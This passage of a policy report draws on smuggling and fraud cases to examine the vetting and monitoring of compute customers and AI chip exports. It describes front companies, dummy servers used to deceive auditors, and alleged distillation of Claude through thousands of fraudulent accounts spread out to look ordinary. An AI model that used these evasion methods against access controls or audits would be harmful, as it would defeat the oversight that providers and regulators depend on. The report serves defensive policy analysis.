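From January to August 2021, Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, registered numerous accounts with two cloud providers under various names and email addresses, some of them from companies he controlled, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. He obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing and mined almost $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*.

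Parks told one provider that he was building a global online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once. The company and its students did not exist, but the story gave the provider an innocent explanation for very heavy use. He also deceived the providers into granting him greater privileges and higher levels of service.

His firms worked as front companies but were far cruder than an established importer that smugglers have bought. A provider could have asked for a website, a contract or the name of one student. The providers accepted a plan for a business that didn't yet exist, as did the official who licensed GAO's empty office in 2015.

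They did ask Parks about suspicious data usage and his growing unpaid balances, but he deflected their questions. Prosecutors did not say what finally exposed him. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. He also had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz.

Neither man could have made a profit if he had paid for the computing. Parks mined less than 30 cents' worth of cryptocurrency for every dollar's worth of computing he took. Ho sold 203 of his roughly 1,470 coins for about 350,000 Singapore dollars. At that price, all his coins would have been worth about 2.5 million, a third of the 7.5 million the computing cost.

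Their schemes therefore depended on leaving bills unpaid, which any provider will eventually investigate. A well-funded organisation that wanted computing for a forbidden purpose could pay on time. A good payment record is a sensible reason to give a customer credit, but weak evidence of how the customer uses the computers.

### Dummy servers in the Supermicro case

In the chip cases, the buyers generally paid their suppliers. American law requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China and Hong Kong, so a buyer who intends to send them there without one has to claim a different destination. The seller needs to know both who the customer is and where the hardware will end up.

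In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert such servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, did not name the manufacturer. Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) confirmed the same day, in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), that all three were associated with it.

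According to the indictment, Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro delivered the servers to that company, which had a logistics firm repackage them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants and the company's executives allegedly prepared false records so that Supermicro would approve the orders.

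Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports often give as the value of the technology diverted. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the company was based in Thailand and that the servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving the banned hardware.

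When Supermicro's compliance team wanted to see the machines, the defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of the servers that had already gone to China. They used some for a Supermicro audit in August 2025 and later put some of the same dummies in a rented warehouse for inspectors from the U.S. Department of Commerce.

Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded the third defendant, a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, preparing for the Commerce inspection. He and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. The indictment dates this to December 2025 and also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

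If the allegations are true, an auditor who found matching serial numbers would have learned only that someone had attached the right stickers. The defendants would have deceived auditors much as the hauliers in Los Angeles are accused of deceiving customs examiners.

Simple changes could make such a visit much harder to fake. Auditors could switch on a random sample of servers, since a replica would not start. They could also arrive unannounced. The brokers had the dummies ready, so they must have known the inspection was coming.

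Even a good audit in August would have come about three months after the $510 million of shipments. Prosecutors did not say whether the dummies fooled anyone or what first made investigators suspicious, so the case shows how someone might try to defeat an inspection but not how well the inspection worked.

The alleged insiders worked for the seller, Supermicro, whereas most insiders in the cargo cases worked for carriers, ports or the state. Liaw sat on Supermicro's board and was its senior vice president for business development. A compliance officer may find it hard to doubt a customer whose orders a co-founder supports. The Southeast Asian company was evidently a very large customer, but nothing in the announcement indicates that it had passed a special vetting programme, and Supermicro still had to approve its orders.

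### Where the prosecution stood in October 2026

Only Sun had admitted guilt by October 2026.

| Person | Role according to prosecutors | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun | Broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts; sentencing due in September 2027 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Co-founder, executive and board member | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Manager in the Taiwan office | Has not appeared in court |

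Sun's plea, part of a deal with prosecutors, covers conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The plea considerably strengthens the prosecutors' account of a diversion scheme, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang knew or did.

Published dates for Liaw's trial conflict. In June, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that the court had moved the trial to March 2027 because a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro that might help the defence. When Sun pleaded guilty, Tom's Hardware still gave the trial date as 2 November 2026. March 2027 seems more likely because the June report describes a specific delay and its cause.

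Supermicro is not a defendant. It told Fortune (2026) that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it maintains "a robust compliance program". *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, because he has left the board.

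Supermicro has an interest in presenting itself as the victim. Prosecutors also describe its compliance team as the target of the deception, which partly supports its account. But it received the money for the servers, and shareholders have sued it for allegedly concealing how much it depended on illicit sales to China. As with MSC, whether a company's controls were reasonable is a separate question from whether its leaders took part.

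### Small companies with large orders

Alan Hao Hsu's company, Hao Global, is a clearer example of a front company. Hsu, from the Houston area, admitted smuggling offences involving $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors for training and running AI models. The scheme ran from October 2024 to May 2025. Prosecutors said he bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and used false shipping documents to send them abroad, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

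The U.S. Attorney in Houston, Nicholas Ganjei, said Hao Global was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Hsu had received more than $50 million in transfers from companies and people with links to China, including a logistics firm in Hong Kong. The authorities seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and said they had stopped about $100 million more from leaving the country.

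A check of the firm's accounts might have raised the question of how it could afford $160 million in chips. It is unclear what the supplier asked or what first led investigators to Hsu, so it would be unfair to conclude that the supplier ignored an obvious warning. Ganjei described the conviction as the first in an AI diversion case. Hsu's sentencing was set for February 2026.

Prosecutors in California made similar allegations about ALX Solutions, a company that opened shortly after the United States tightened its chip export rules in 2022. They accused Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of using it to send hundreds of H100 chips to China without a licence. More than 20 shipments officially went to freight forwarders in Southeast Asia, but the payments came from companies in China and Hong Kong, according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*. One shipment was worth $28.4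 million, and American officials could not find its supposed recipient in Singapore.

These are allegations, whereas Hsu pleaded guilty. In both cases, though, the money came from somewhere other than the goods' supposed destination. A supplier can check for this warning sign without visiting a warehouse, but it would need to look at who pays for each order, because a check of the company when it becomes a customer would not cover later payments.

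Nvidia responded to the ALX charges by saying that it works only with known partners and that all its sales comply with American export law. Supermicro, which reportedly supplied ALX with more than 200 H100 chips, said it strictly follows the rules. Even if both statements are accurate, Nvidia would learn little about Supermicro's customers from knowing Supermicro.

Nvidia has also opposed building tracking features or remote off-switches into its chips, arguing that attackers could exploit them. That is a serious concern for chips in hospitals or vehicles. But without such features, sellers depend more on documents and site visits, and the Supermicro defendants are accused of faking both.

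In October 2026 American prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, and Taiwan has indicted nine more people for smuggling newer Nvidia chips. These new cases are poor evidence that smuggling is growing, because the FBI says export violations are now among its highest priorities, and closer attention produces more cases, as it did with MSC's ships.

All these prosecutions concern hardware that allegedly crossed, or was meant to cross, a border. An intermediary could instead leave the servers where they are and let barred users work on them over the internet. Inspecting or counting the servers would not reveal this, because they would be genuine, working and at the right address. To detect it, the supplier would have to know who was using them.

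### Fraudulent accounts at AI companies

Someone who wants the abilities of an advanced AI model may not need chips. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying abilities from its model Claude by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic alleges that these three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and regional access restrictions.

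They allegedly used these accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account. A busy but honest customer might also reach that number. Some accounts may have been very active, but spreading the work over thousands of accounts would make each one look more ordinary. Cocaine smugglers have similarly moved to smaller loads.

Ho wanted a large allowance on one account, whereas this method could work with modest allowances on many accounts. If each account could have made 100 times as many exchanges, about 240 accounts would have been enough to reach the same total, so higher limits for trusted customers could make their accounts much more attractive to steal or obtain by fraud. The published totals do not show how many of the 24,000 accounts, if any, had special standing.

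Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with the companies it accuses and benefits if customers and governments believe that those companies' models owe their quality to copying. But it can see its own account records directly, so its count deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. No court has tested the accusation, and readers cannot tell from the totals alone how Anthropic linked the accounts to one another or to the three companies.

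OpenAI, another American competitor, told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security, a publication on law and national security. Similar reports from two companies make the accusation more credible than either would alone, but the companies share a commercial interest, so OpenAI's claim isn't fully independent support.

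If the accusations are accurate, closing the accounts would have limited value. Customs officers who seize a container recover the cocaine in it, and the authorities stopped some of Hsu's chips, but an AI company that closes a fraudulent account cannot take back the answers it has already given. Checks made afterwards are therefore less useful for AI services than for cargo, unless they are quick enough to interrupt a long campaign.

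### Who actually had privileged standing

The cases vary in how much the customer gained from being trusted.

| Case | Route of abuse | Standing | What first exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | Borrowed status | Privileged: premium services and deferred billing | Unpaid bills |
| Parks | Front companies | Privileged: higher levels of service | Not disclosed |
| Supermicro servers (one guilty plea, otherwise alleged) | Insiders at the seller, with an intermediary | Large customer; no special programme known | Not disclosed |
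| Hao Global | Front company | Apparently an ordinary buyer | Unclear |
| ALX Solutions (alleged) | Possible front company | Apparently an ordinary buyer | Unclear |
| Claude accounts (Anthropic's allegation) | False accounts | Unclear | Unclear |

Only Ho and Parks clearly received better treatment than an ordinary new customer. They got it through persuasion, so their cases are evidence of how cloud providers responded to a plausible story between 2017 and 2021. They are much weaker evidence about a programme that carefully vets a company's owners, finances and intended work before granting any privileges. They do suggest that such a programme would have to guard against, among other things, people who falsely claim to represent a customer that has already passed vetting.

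None of the six cases involves a corrupt official who approved a customer or a licence. Such corruption may be rare, or investigators may not have looked for it yet, or smugglers may not have needed it yet.

Known cases probably also overrepresent customers who gave a supplier a reason to complain. Ho left AWS with unpaid bills, and Anthropic says it lost valuable knowledge to competitors. A vetted customer that paid promptly, kept its servers at the declared address and secretly used them for forbidden work would cause its supplier no such loss. To find that customer, the supplier or a regulator would have to examine how customers use computing even when nothing seems wrong.

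## What the cargo record suggests for pre-verified compute customers

The American government already lets some approved organisations receive advanced AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment, and in the second half of 2026 it twice changed the rules on who qualifies. None of these arrangements appears to have a public record of misuse comparable to GAO's audit of CTPAT. Safeguards for them must therefore be inferred from the cargo record, and the inference is stronger where a computing case has followed the same pattern.

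### What pre-verification exists in late 2026

| Scheme | Status | What it relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Validated end-user status for overseas data centres | Created in October 2024, abolished in November 2026 | Licences for individual chip shipments |
| General validated end-user status | Still available | Licences for individual shipments of approved goods |
| Approved list for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | In force since July 2026 | Licences for advanced chips and, for some recipients, other sensitive goods |
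| Exemption for American-owned recipients in five countries | In force since November 2026 | A new chip licence requirement, in return for monthly reports |
| Customer identification by cloud providers | Proposed in January 2024, apparently still not in force | Nothing for customers, but the government could exempt a provider |
| AI companies' vetted access for cyber and biology work | In use, on each company's own terms | Refusals that other users would meet |

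The data-centre status was the closest equivalent to CTPAT. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the U.S. Commerce Department's export-control agency, asked applicants to list their current and potential customers, explain how much computing each use required, and describe which employees had access to the machines. It also considered whether applicants would accept on-site reviews by American officials, and approved data centres had to report twice a year, according to the Federal Register (2024).

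On 19 November 2026 BIS published a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule abolished the data-centre status but kept the general one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much work chips can do. That limit is equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which took the figure from TechCrunch.

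The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the monthly reports are filed. BIS in effect trusts these companies because of where they or their parents are based, without vetting each one.

The rule left the UAE list in place. That list covers UAE government agencies, two Emirati companies (G42 and Core42), and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries. The Secretary of Commerce is supposed to decide on a new applicant within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Approved recipients must still obey the general rules on forbidden users and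 uses.

The 2024 proposal would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report on large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). BIS noted that other industries already do similar checks. Providers without an exemption would also have to certify their customer identification programmes every year (Clifford Chance, 2024). The consultation closed in April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* also lists the proposal as not yet enacted.

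AI companies' own programmes instead give vetted security firms and laboratories help that a public model may refuse, such as finding a software flaw or planning an experiment with a dangerous virus. The company decides whom to trust and can change its terms without a new regulation.

### Front companies and resale

The cargo programmes suggest that vetting will stop newly invented companies more often than established ones with a hidden new owner. The computing cases provide little evidence about the second kind, because Charles Parks and Alan Hao Hsu used crude front companies and neither had to pass anything like CTPAT's vetting. There is no documented case of someone buying a pre-verified company to get its computing power. That danger is an inference, and even in cargo it is based more on reasoning than on criminal convictions.

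Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that was a major buyer from Nvidia, also faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the allegations are true, size and a long relationship with the seller were poor evidence of where the chips went. But the allegations are unproven, and a major customer has not necessarily passed a vetting programme.

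The safeguard is to check who owns and controls a customer when it joins, whenever that changes, and again at a fixed date. The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027, less than nine months after it began, unless BIS acts. CTPAT's validations can be four years apart. The UAE list sets no expiry date for the eight American companies, and their subsidiaries gain approval without applying. The parent companies are well known, so a hidden owner is unlikely, but BIS may know much less about a subsidiary's local managers and customers.

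Checking who owns a customer does not reveal resale, because a genuine company with honest shareholders can still rent its chips to someone else. Under the November rule, a supplier has to obtain information about a foreign data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

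Operators may need to know about their customers' customers, but existing contracts may not entitle them to that information, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). A provider should therefore write disclosure and audit rights into the contract before granting any privileges.

Nvidia told customers it would not sell to those that rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, which relayed a CNBC report. A percentage limit is a weak safeguard for very large customers. A customer with 10,000 H100 chips could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and stay within the limit, although this is more than six times the amount at which the November rule requires a licence.

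### Stolen and borrowed credentials

A password has the same weakness as a container's PIN code, because a thief can use it as easily as its owner can. Ho Jun Jia obtained computing from AWS in a games executive's name, which is good evidence for the comparison, although it is only one case.

Providers can reduce this risk by tying access to named people and registered machines. An employee might have to use a physical security key on a computer the provider recognises, so that a stolen password is not enough. When someone asks for a much larger allowance, the provider should also call a contact it recorded during vetting, because an impostor who controls the account's email could answer any question sent there.

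These measures work only if the provider correctly identified the person. GAO's investigators obtained genuine port workers' cards under false identities, and a security key can also be issued to someone using a false name. A key also won't stop an employee whom a criminal has bribed or threatened.

Limiting what each customer's status covers would make that status less valuable to steal. The UAE list already approves G42 and Core42 for advanced chips but not for the military and other sensitive goods that the American companies may receive. An AI company could similarly let a security firm use a model's hacking abilities without unlocking its biology abilities. The models of trusted lanes support such limits in principle, but nobody seems to have measured their effect in computing.

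### Insiders at the customer and the supplier

The computing equivalent of a bribed port worker would be an engineer who is allowed to start large jobs and runs one for an outsider. None of the computing cases involves such an engineer at a vetted customer. The alleged insiders in the Supermicro case worked for the seller, and the co-founder among them denies the charges. The evidence therefore gives some support to watching the seller's senior staff, but the warning about customers' engineers is based only on the cargo record.

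Dividing up decisions would help at both the provider and the customer. The salesperson responsible for an account should not be able to raise its limits or dismiss an alert about it. At the customer, a second person could approve any job above a certain size. Rotterdam customs made a similar change when it separated choosing inspections from carrying them out.

Providers also need logs that the people using or selling the computing power cannot alter. The logs should record who started a job, raised a limit or closed an alert, and the reason given. Someone outside the sales team has to read them. Two people can still conspire, and a junior compliance officer may hesitate to challenge a founder, so the officer should be able to report directly to the board.

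Requiring second approvals only for large jobs and increased limits would leave most work as quick as before.

### Officials and provider staff

The computing equivalent of a corrupt customs officer would be an official who approves an unsuitable chip buyer, or a cloud provider's employee who switches off a check. None of the documented computing cases involves a corrupt official, so this comparison is the least supported.

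In the closest case, the problem was that the customer did not know what its provider's staff were doing, rather than corruption. Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade. It developed an arrangement called "digital escorts" to work around a requirement that people handling sensitive data be American citizens or permanent residents. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that senior Pentagon officials said they had not known about the arrangement until journalists reported it. A law now bars engineers in China and other adversary countries from such work.

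The case shows that a very powerful customer can misunderstand who has access to its systems, though it does not show that any engineer misused that access. An outside auditor should therefore examine the provider's staff and contractors as well as its customers.

Auditors should also review government approvals. BIS issued the UAE rule without a public comment period, and outsiders can see who is on the list but not the assessments behind it. Nothing suggests that anyone approved a company improperly, but an auditor who could read both successful and rejected applications would be more likely to notice if someone did. Submitting covert applications would be an even better check, as GAO's tests of radioactive-materials licensing showed.

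### One account, followed step by step

Suppose a medical software company passes vetting and is allowed to rent up to 2,000 H100 chips from a data centre in an allied country. For a year it uses about 400, mostly during working hours. Its use then rises to 1,400 and stays there day and night, because somebody at the company has begun running jobs for another firm that the provider does not know about.

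The provider can see several signs of a change:

- the company is using far more chips than its declared work required;
- one employee's credentials start most of the new jobs;
- large amounts of data arrive from an unfamiliar network;
- a company that the provider has never dealt with pays part of the bill.

It may be unable to see whose model the chips are training or who will receive it. Each sign could also have an innocent explanation, such as a new hospital contract or a research deadline. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) recommends asking who signed the contract, who ultimately benefits, and whether the use has changed since the chips were installed.

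Suspending every account that triggers an alert would be a mistake. Imagine a provider with 1,000 vetted customers, five of whom secretly work for someone else. If its software flags four of those five and 5 per cent of the honest customers, the provider would suspend about 54 accounts, and about 50 of them would belong to honest customers.

The provider should first contact the manager it recorded during vetting. If a dishonest engineer is responsible, the manager will probably be surprised and can help stop the jobs. If the company itself is reselling the computing power, the manager may lie, as Parks did when his providers questioned him. The provider should therefore ask for evidence it can check with another source, such as the hospital's contract.

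The other firm's identity also matters legally. The extra 1,000 chips provide about 16 million units of processing performance, so if the firm is Chinese, the data centre would need BIS's authorisation. With 600 extra chips, the total would be about 9.6 million, which is below the limit. Even then, the customer would have hidden a third party from a provider that trusted it, so the provider should start asking questions well below the legal limit.

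A written procedure might look like this:

| What has happened | What the provider does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Use rises well above the declared plan | Asks the recorded contact for an explanation within two days | Monitoring staff |
| The customer gives no explanation that the provider can verify | Returns the account to ordinary limits and checks | A compliance officer |
| The provider confirms an undisclosed third party | Suspends the customer's pre-verified status and preserves the logs | A panel without sales staff |
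| The same thing happens after reinstatement | Removes the status, or records why not | The panel, with an outside reviewer |

The last row follows most directly from GAO's findings. CBP reinstated the airline in GAO's sample and then recorded no action in response to another 76 incidents, without written criteria or stated reasons. A compute provider has an added incentive to overlook repeat incidents because the customer pays it.

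Thresholds should account for how much computing a customer uses, because the largest customers will trigger more alerts and a simple count would be unfair to them. The panel should treat a company that reports its own dishonest engineer more leniently than one that hides him, or companies will learn to keep quiet. The provider can publish the procedure without publishing the exact figures that trigger an alert.

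Returning an account to ordinary checks is a useful middle step because it lets an honest customer keep working while the provider investigates. This step would be too weak if the provider suspected a dangerous training run, so the compliance officer should also be able to pause a job immediately and have the panel review the decision the next day.

BIS can refuse a licence, but it depends on providers to notice much of the misuse. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Reports from several providers could also reveal that a customer had split its work among them, which no single provider could see.

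### How computing differs from cargo

The best argument against relying on the cargo record is that a cloud provider can monitor its customers continuously. It can automatically record every job and measure chip use itself, whereas customs starts with what the trader declares. Pre-verification could therefore save a vetted customer paperwork and waiting time without reducing this automatic monitoring.

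This is a real advantage, but usage records are more like the shipping data that customs already screens than like an opened container. They show how much computing someone used, but often not why or for whom. Staff also have to investigate the alerts, just as CBP's officers have to look at scanner images. Continuous monitoring does little for chips that a company sells outright, since the seller normally can't see what happens to them after delivery.

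A second difference is that one large training run may do more harm than many small jobs. Suppose 99 small cases of misuse each cause one unit of harm and one large run causes 1,000. A provider that stops all the small cases but misses the large run stops 99 per cent of the cases but only 9 per cent of the harm. The break-even calculation for cargo uses the average detection rate, which would be a poor measure of this provider's success.

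Large runs are also easier to notice, because they use many chips for a long time. A reasonable rule would let trusted customers start ordinary jobs freely but require a fresh check before any very large one. This rule is an inference from Meng's argument about attackers who need to succeed only once. It would not prevent harm that takes little computing, such as asking a few well-chosen questions of a model with advanced biology knowledge.

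#### Privacy

Monitoring could expose patients' data, trade secrets or unpublished research, even when the customer has done nothing wrong. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, raised similar concerns about the 2024 identification proposal. Providers would have to keep foreign customers' names, payment details, telephone numbers and the time of each login, and American users would have to prove that they were American. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, CDT also argued that the proposal would force providers to give the government information that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, prohibits them from disclosing without legal process.

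A provider can partly protect customers' privacy by collecting less data. It can learn a lot from the size, timing and ownership of jobs without reading the data inside them. It could delete routine records after a fixed period and open a customer's files only with the customer's consent or through a legal process. But deleting records early would make it harder to investigate misuse discovered years later.

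#### Moving to other suppliers

Strict controls may also push customers elsewhere. When the United States restricted chip sales to China, data centres in Southeast Asia bought more chips and rented the computing to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover computing capacity provided as a service. The November rule reverses that approach for large amounts of AI computing. BIS had itself supported a bill to give it the necessary authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

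Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule now applies to American-controlled chips in any country and to intermediaries that train models for restricted companies. This makes it harder to escape the controls by moving to another data centre that uses the same chips, but it does not stop anyone from buying Chinese chips.

A former congressman makes that objection in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and now says this encouraged foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. He fears the same for AI and cites Huawei's shipments of AI accelerators in China, which rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026. The satellite example is a fair warning, but the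 Huawei figures do not show how much of the growth came from American controls, since Chinese demand for AI chips may have been rising anyway.

He was writing against three bills, including the Chip Security Act. Congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach that act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Senator Elizabeth Warren described one aim as tagging exported chips to reveal which country they are in. Tagging could expose smuggled hardware, but it would not expose the undisclosed firm in the medical company's account, because those chips never moved.

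Pre-verification can keep honest customers from leaving if joining is cheap and the benefits are real. A programme that is expensive to join could drive them away, and the damage could go beyond lost sales. If small laboratories and start-ups give up on the vetting while well-funded front companies persist, the programme moves closer to the break-even point beyond which a trusted lane helps wrongdoers. No published figures show who would drop out, so a provider would have to record which applicants abandon the process and ask them why.
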